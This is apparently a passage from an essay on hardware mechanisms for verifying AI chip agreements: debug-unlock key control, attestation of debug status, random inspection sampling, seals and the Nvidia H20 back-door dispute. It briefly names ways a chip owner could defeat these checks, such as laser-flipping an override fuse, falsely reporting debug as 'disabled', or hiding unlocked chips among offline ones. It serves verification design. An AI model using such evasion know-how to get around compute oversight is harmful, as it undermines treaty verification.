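| Who can unlock | Who could cheat | Who could block repairs | What one stolen key opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker alone | the maker, its staff, or a government that can give it orders | the maker or its government | every chip that accepts the key, up to the key's level |
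| The host state alone | the host state | the host state | every chip in the country that accepts the key |
| Both must sign | both together, or a thief with both keys | either one | nothing |
| Nobody | an attacker who gets around the lock | repairs that need debug access are impossible | there is no key |

On most chips today, the maker or its customer controls the unlock keys. Leaving them with the maker makes some sense for an export control, because the maker's government wants the rule to hold. It works less well for a treaty that limits both countries, because the maker's government could order the maker to unlock chips in the government's own data centres, and the other country would have no say.

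Giving the host state sole control of the unlock keys would defeat an export control, since the host may want the chips unrestricted. It would reassure a host government that fears a foreign company could unlock chips in its data centres. But that government could also protect a cheating owner by refusing to unlock a chip that might contain evidence of tampering.

Requiring signatures from both the maker and the host state prevents either from unlocking chips alone. Caliptra already checks two signatures, made by different methods, and stores one hash that covers both public keys. In principle, the maker could hold one private key and the host state the other, without changing the circuit. But Caliptra uses two methods so that the lock stays secure if somebody breaks one. If the host state held the ML-DSA key and built a quantum computer that could forge elliptic-curve signatures, it could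 unlock chips alone. It would be safer to give each side both kinds of key and have the chip check four signatures.

Either side could still block every repair. Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept a firmware update approved by any *k* of *n* parties. The same rule could govern debug unlocks. A neutral body would hold a third key, and any two of the three keys could unlock a chip.

To see the effect, suppose each party has a 2 per cent chance of losing its key to a thief during the chips' lifetime, and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a particular repair. If these events are independent, the chances are:

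| Signatures required | Thieves can unlock chips | Repair is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 2% | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.04% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% |

The percentages are invented, and the parties may not be independent. A maker is unlikely to refuse an order from its own government, so the maker and the government should count as one party.

The proposals already call for shared control of powers other than debug access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that chips reject updates that lack the consent of several countries, and CNAS suggests that several governments and companies could have to agree before a licence is created. Shared control of debug access would achieve little without shared control of updates, because a maker that could sign firmware alone could release a version that doesn't check for the second signature on a debug unlock.

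Petrie recommends using a different licence key for each batch of chips, so that one stolen key doesn't work on all of them. Using a different unlock key for each batch would also limit the damage from a stolen unlock key. With a million chips in 100 batches, though, one stolen key would still open 10,000 chips, which is as many as Petrie hopes to protect.

Petrie also advises keeping backups of licence keys in several places, because chips would permanently stop working if every copy were lost. Losing an unlock key is less serious, since the chips keep running and only some repairs become impossible. Its holders could therefore keep fewer copies, which would reduce the risk of theft.

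If nobody can unlock a chip, data centres need another way to deal with failures. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare AI chips in each sealed enclosure, so the system keeps working after a few chips fail. This is easier in a system like Nvidia's NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in a grid like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

### How a chip can report whether debug is open

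An inspector in another country can't watch every debug port, but can ask the chips for signed reports. RFC 9711, an internet standard published in 2025, defines a common format for attestations, including a field for debug status with five possible values:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Enabled | some debug function is open now |
| Disabled | everything is closed now, but may have been open earlier |
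| Disabled since boot | everything has been closed since the device started |
| Disabled permanently | only the manufacturer can reopen debug |
| Disabled fully and permanently | nobody can reopen debug, including the manufacturer |

The second value, "disabled", is too weak for a governance chip. An owner could open debug, change the result of the licence check, close debug and then truthfully report "disabled". An inspector should insist on at least "disabled since boot". Even that value doesn't show what happened before the last restart, so the chip could also keep a permanent count of its debug unlocks and include it in each report.

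The name "disabled permanently" is misleading to an inspector, because the manufacturer alone still holds the keys and can get in. The fifth value means that nobody holds them. The standard has no value for a chip that needs signatures from two countries. Such a chip could also report the hashes of the public keys it accepts, which would let each country check that its own key is among them.

A remote user needs to know which mode a chip is in as well as what software it is running. Nvidia's confidential computing, for example, protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server, but it also has a developer mode with protections turned off so that programmers can use debugging and measurement tools. Programs run in much the same way in both modes, so someone who checked only which program was running could mistake one mode for the other.

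The developer mode concerns software tools, so a report that it is off wouldn't show whether the chip's scan chains and JTAG port are closed. Nvidia also doesn't claim that the feature withstands sophisticated physical tampering, according to Petrie and Aarne.

A debug report can be wrong if the root of trust reads the fuse that disables debug, but a separate register can override that fuse. An owner who flips the override with a laser, as Plin did on the RP2350, opens the port while the chip still reports that debug is closed. The root of trust should instead read the signal that actually opens the port. That still wouldn't reveal an undocumented port or stop an owner who had stolen the device secret from signing a false report.

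Caliptra erases a chip's secrets before opening debug, so the chip can't sign a report that debug is open, and the inspector has to treat a missing report as a warning. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each AI chip regularly send a message that all is well, and investigating any chip that stops.

Chips can go silent for many innocent reasons, though, including power cuts and broken network cards. If 1 per cent of 10,000 chips are offline on an ordinary day, an owner could hide a few dozen unlocked chips among that hundred. The inspector would need to see some of the silent chips in person.

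### Opening a sample of chips

Inspectors need to know whether the factory built the agreed design and whether the owner has altered the chips since. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections of chip factories and checks that new chips contain the required governance features. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of chips and photographing their circuits.

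If the factory has added a hidden debug port to the design, every copy will have it, and inspecting a few chips may be enough to find it. Inspectors should choose chips that are already in data centres, because a factory that selected its own samples could make a small batch without the port for inspection.

An owner's tampering affects individual chips, so finding it takes a larger sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors arrive at short notice and name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, so that the operator can't choose what to show them. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, they would need to check the following numbers to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip:

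| Altered chips | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |

These numbers hold only if inspectors recognise an altered chip when they examine it. Opening a chip usually destroys it, and destroying 294 chips at $30,000 each would cost nearly $9 million. Inspectors could open only a handful and use cheaper checks on the rest.

Photographs can show the circuit of the debug lock, but ordinary images may not show whether a tiny fuse or antifuse is set. A chip could have the agreed circuits and still be in a test state with debug open, so inspectors should also connect a tool to the JTAG port, read the life-cycle state, and try to use scan and debug without permission. The owner will want the chip's memory cleared first, since an inspector who got in could copy a valuable AI model.

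A seal can show whether anyone has opened a server since the last inspection. To protect debug access, seals are useful on the board's test connector and on the join between the chip and its cooler, which an attacker has to remove to aim a laser at the silicon. Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would be hard to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed, especially with cameras running all day. Technicians also remove coolers for ordinary repairs, so somebody would have to witness the work and fit a new seal.

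Comparing photographs with a design requires access to the design, which is a trade secret. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral bodies to verify chips and ways to share data that protect companies' secrets. It found that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several and concentrating on the most important chips.

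### Checking a smaller chip instead

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a debug connection could be almost anywhere among them. Petrie and Aarne's separate processor would be much smaller, and its designers could publish the complete design without revealing how the AI chip works. Inspectors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen copies of the processor.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also argues for separate hardware, because features built into AI chips will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair, unless governments and companies make a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips. Making a feature on the AI chip more secure may also mean delaying or changing the whole chip, which its maker has commercial reasons to resist. With separate hardware, the maker could permanently close debug on the small processor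 and keep a debug unlock for the large AI chip.

The AI chip's debug port would still matter. In one of Petrie and Aarne's designs, all data entering and leaving the AI chip passes through a component that the small processor controls, for example in its network card. The fastest such cards carry about 100 gigabytes a second. A JTAG wire shifting ten million bits a second carries 1.25 megabytes, about 80,000 times less, so an owner could hardly use the port to feed a training job. But a few bits sent through it might be enough to switch on a faster connection that bypasses the network card. The port therefore has to be inside the sealed enclosure, where a repair firm can't reach it without breaking the seal.

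### Accounting for engineering samples

Inspecting the chips in a data centre won't reveal what has happened to engineering samples, which have debug open from the start.

In 2019, the news site Motherboard reported that dealers on a grey market were selling prototype iPhones, made for Apple's internal use, for thousands of dollars. The prototypes lacked many of the restrictions on ordinary iPhones, so security researchers used them to study software that Apple normally keeps hidden, including the software on the Secure Enclave, which protects the phone's keys. Their findings could help them attack ordinary iPhones, which shared much of the prototypes' design.

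A sample of a governance chip would be useful in the same way. A few hundred samples would add little computing power compared with the 10,000 chips that Petrie worries about, so an attacker would value them mainly as something to study.

CNAS recommends tracking who owns data-centre AI chips. For engineering samples, the record would have to start at the factory, before any sale. The maker could give each sample a number and an identity key that identifies it to inspectors as a sample, and check regularly that the borrower still has it. When the work ends, the borrower could return the sample or move it to the scrapped state in front of a witness. If a sample went missing, the maker would at least know that somebody may be studying the design.

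The maker could also disable most of the computing units on some samples. A firmware programmer may need only a few units of each kind. This wouldn't work for every sample, because a server builder testing the cooling system needs a chip that runs at full power.

### The dispute over back doors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no evidence of a back door in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

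A chip maker's denial that it has a remote way in doesn't settle the question of debug access, because JTAG normally requires physical access to the board. The maker could hold debug keys for every chip it sells and the denial would still be true. A government worried about back doors would do better to ask who can authorize a debug unlock, what the unlock gives access to, and whether the chip reports it.

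A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published the company's case against kill switches. Besides warning about hackers, he objected that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control. He rejected comparisons with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's user chooses and controls that feature. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the American government built-in access and had security weaknesses.

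Supporters of governance features use the Clipper chip as a warning too. CNAS contrasts it with Apple's Secure Enclave, which also restricts what can run on a device but protects the user's privacy. CNAS doesn't advocate a power to shut down chips at will, and says an offline licence doesn't imply one.

An authorizer that can't stop a chip immediately can still stop it by refusing to renew its licence, but only once the current licence runs out. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, to give operators time to restore a broken connection. Longer licences would protect customers better against a hostile authorizer, but they would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

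Reber's warning about hackers applies more to some attacks than to others. A thief who stole a licence key could run chips without permission but couldn't use the key to stop anyone else's chips. To shut down a data centre, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or block the delivery of new licences, so Petrie recommends backups and emergency routes such as satellite links.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* recommends publishing the design of a governance feature so that AI developers can see what it does. This might answer Beijing's question better than a denial from Nvidia, if Chinese inspectors could also check that the chips matched the design. But the paper acknowledges that publication could make a chip's security easier to bypass. The engineers best placed to look for a back door in an exported chip may also work for the country whose chip use the feature restricts.
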